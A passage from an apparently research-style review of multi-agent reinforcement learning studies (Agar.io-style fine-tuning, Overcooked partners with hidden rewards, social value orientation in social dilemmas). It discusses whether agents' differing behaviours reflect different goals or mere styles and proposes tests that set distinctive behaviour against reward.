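| Standard, before fine-tuning | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | not given |
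| Standard, after | 4.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | not given |
| Aggressive, before fine-tuning | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, after | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the aggressive version, attacks almost doubled once eating the partner earned reward again, so the agents' earlier indifference to eating each other did not last. Many of these attacks were probably not hostile. The agents had learned to take turns splitting themselves up and letting the other eat some of the pieces. Being eaten carries no penalty here, so both gain, and even a selfish agent has good reason to take part. The researchers call this behaviour "sacrifice", although it is counted as attack.

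The standard version is harder to interpret because joint hunting hardly changed. The agents might still have cared about each other's reward, but joint hunting is also a good strategy for two selfish agents, so fine-tuning would not have discouraged it.

A suitable test would put the two goals in conflict. Suppose the agent can reach either a computer-controlled cell of mass 1 or its smaller partner, of mass 2, before the game ends. Under the original reward, the partner is worth 2 and the cell is worth 1. Under the shared reward, the partner is worth 0, because the agent gains 2 and the partner loses 2, and the cell is worth 0.5. An agent that has fully adopted the original reward should eat its partner, and one that kept the shared goal should go for the cell. The game has to end right afterwards, and the agent has to be able to tell that the end is near, because otherwise a selfish agent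 might spare its partner for the sake of later hunts. For comparison, the researcher should run the same test on agents that trained only on the original reward and on agents that never had the fine-tuning.

*Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, improving an agent while keeping its style of play. It trains game agents on a mixture of new experience and recorded examples of the desired style, with a coefficient that sets the balance between skill and style. Ordinary reward training includes nothing to preserve a style. If an altered trait survives such training, the trait may not have reduced reward, or training may have stopped too soon to remove it. Only the test with competing goals would show whether the agent would give up reward to keep it.

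### Partners who prefer tomatoes

Yu and colleagues used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players earn points by making soup together. One of their kitchens has orders for onion soup and tomato soup, but onion soup earns more because the tomatoes are far away. They trained a set of partners on the game's reward with an established method intended to cover different conventions, but every partner learned to cook only onion soup. An agent trained with these partners then put onions into pots where a human was already cooking tomatoes, which ruined the soup.

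Yu and colleagues created partners with other preferences by giving each one a hidden reward, a random set of weights on events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Many of these rewards led to nearly the same behaviour, so the researchers kept only the partners whose event counts differed most. They then trained a new agent with these partners and others that had been trained on the ordinary reward.

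With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 277.9, while three agents whose partners had all trained on the game's reward scored between 15.6 and 23.3. In a study with 60 people, the new agent was the only one that correctly added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them, and it did about as well as the others when people preferred onions.

The tomato cook plausibly has a different goal, because it gives up points for tomatoes. The hidden reward does not prove this, because Yu and colleagues show that every fixed policy fits some hidden reward. Swapping the positions of the tomatoes and onions would be more informative. A cook whose goal is tomato soup should go to the tomatoes' new position, while one that has only learned a route should go to the old position and pick up onions.

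### Selfish and altruistic agents

Psychologists describe how people weigh their own gains against other people's as an angle, the social value orientation. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built this into the reward. An agent with angle θ receives

cos θ × (its own reward) + sin θ × (the others' average reward).

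An agent with a social value orientation of 0° is selfish, one at 90° cares only about the other players' rewards, and one at a negative angle gains when the others lose. Four agents were trained at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in a stag hunt and in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

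The choice of game matters because the payoffs differ. In a single round of the study's stag hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a defector always gets 2. An agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 1/(2 + 2 tan θ). In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

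| Angle | Stag hunt: cooperates if the partner's chance of cooperating is above | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| −15° | 68% | Always defects |
| 0° | 50% | Always defects |
| 60° | 18% | Always cooperates |
| 75° | 11% | Always cooperates |

In the stag hunt, all four agents would cooperate with a partner that is sure to cooperate and defect against one that is sure to defect. Their goals affect their choice only when they are unsure what the partner will do, and then a selfish agent that trusts its partner looks the same as an altruist. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish and altruistic agents choose differently whatever they expect their partner to do.

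The trained agents behaved consistently with this, although they played many rounds and could mix the two choices. Madhushani and colleagues trained selfish agents to do well against the varied group. In the stag hunt, these agents tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, they defected against everyone. An observer who had seen only the stag hunt might have thought they valued cooperation.

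In another of their games, eating an orange mushroom lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and can destroy the red mushrooms that other agents eat for reward. Agents with low or negative angles sometimes ate the orange mushrooms. An agent that gives up reward to harm others, when it could walk past, gives much better evidence of what it favours than any passing route or opening move.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. Each agent received its own reward minus a penalty for any gap between its target angle and the actual division of rewards. In one game, apples grow in patches, and a patch dies for good once someone eats its last apple. In a mixed population, agents with higher target angles were more likely to leave the last apple. In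 another game, they spent more effort cleaning a river so that apples would grow for everyone. These agents gave up a sure gain for an outcome that their reward favoured, as the definition of a goal requires when outcomes conflict.

Populations of only altruists, with a target of 90°, collected 1,553 apples' worth of reward per episode in the patch game, compared with 588 for selfish populations. But a few of the altruists got most of that reward. On a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same), the altruists scored 0.29 and the selfish agents 0.90. Most of the altruists left the apples to others, and a minority specialised in eating them.

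These agents had the same reward formula, but their policies seem to favour different outcomes. The difference could also be a division of labour, since an altruist can't give apples away unless somebody takes them. McKee and colleagues say that such specialists keep to the same role however the group around them changes, which counts against a flexible division of labour. The agents might still keep to their roles because their behaviour is rigid, rather than because they favour different outcomes. To test this, a researcher could check that the non-eaters know how to harvest apples, then put five of them together and see whether any starts to eat.

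### Is most of the diversity stylistic?

When policies have to win the same game, they differ mostly in how they win. Evidence from varied rewards supports this indirectly. In the tomato kitchen, training on the game's own reward removed every partner that would have given up reward for tomatoes. When Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents on purely selfish rewards, all four behaved much alike, and their behavior diverged only when the reward angles varied. Under a fixed reward, differences that reduce reward tend to disappear, and those that remain reduce it little, such as where a paddle waits.

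This argument covers only conflicts that came up in training. If a football team's second attacker always takes the shot and usually scores, the team may be trying to score or trying to get the ball to that attacker, and training does not favor either goal. The argument also requires a single outcome that is best for everybody, but the stag hunt has two stable outcomes and the altruists' game needs both givers and takers. It does not apply to the chess players with a diversity reward, because their search also gives weight to something besides the result.

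The word "style" adds some confusion. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a player's style as an expression of its beliefs, values and intentions, not just a pattern in its moves. Two players with different styles in this sense may well have different goals. A study can therefore report many playstyles while leaving open whether the players have the same goals.

A different goal would also have been hard to detect in the studies with a fixed reward. They measured win rates, positions and passing routes, and often relied on researchers watching the games. None of them tested a policy in a situation where its distinctive behavior conflicted with winning. For the football team, a researcher could have the defender mark the second attacker closely and leave the first with an open shot. If the first attacker shoots, passing to the second was a strategy rather than a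 goal. If the team passes anyway and loses the ball, the researcher should next check whether the first attacker ever learned to shoot, by giving it the same shot with no teammates on the field.
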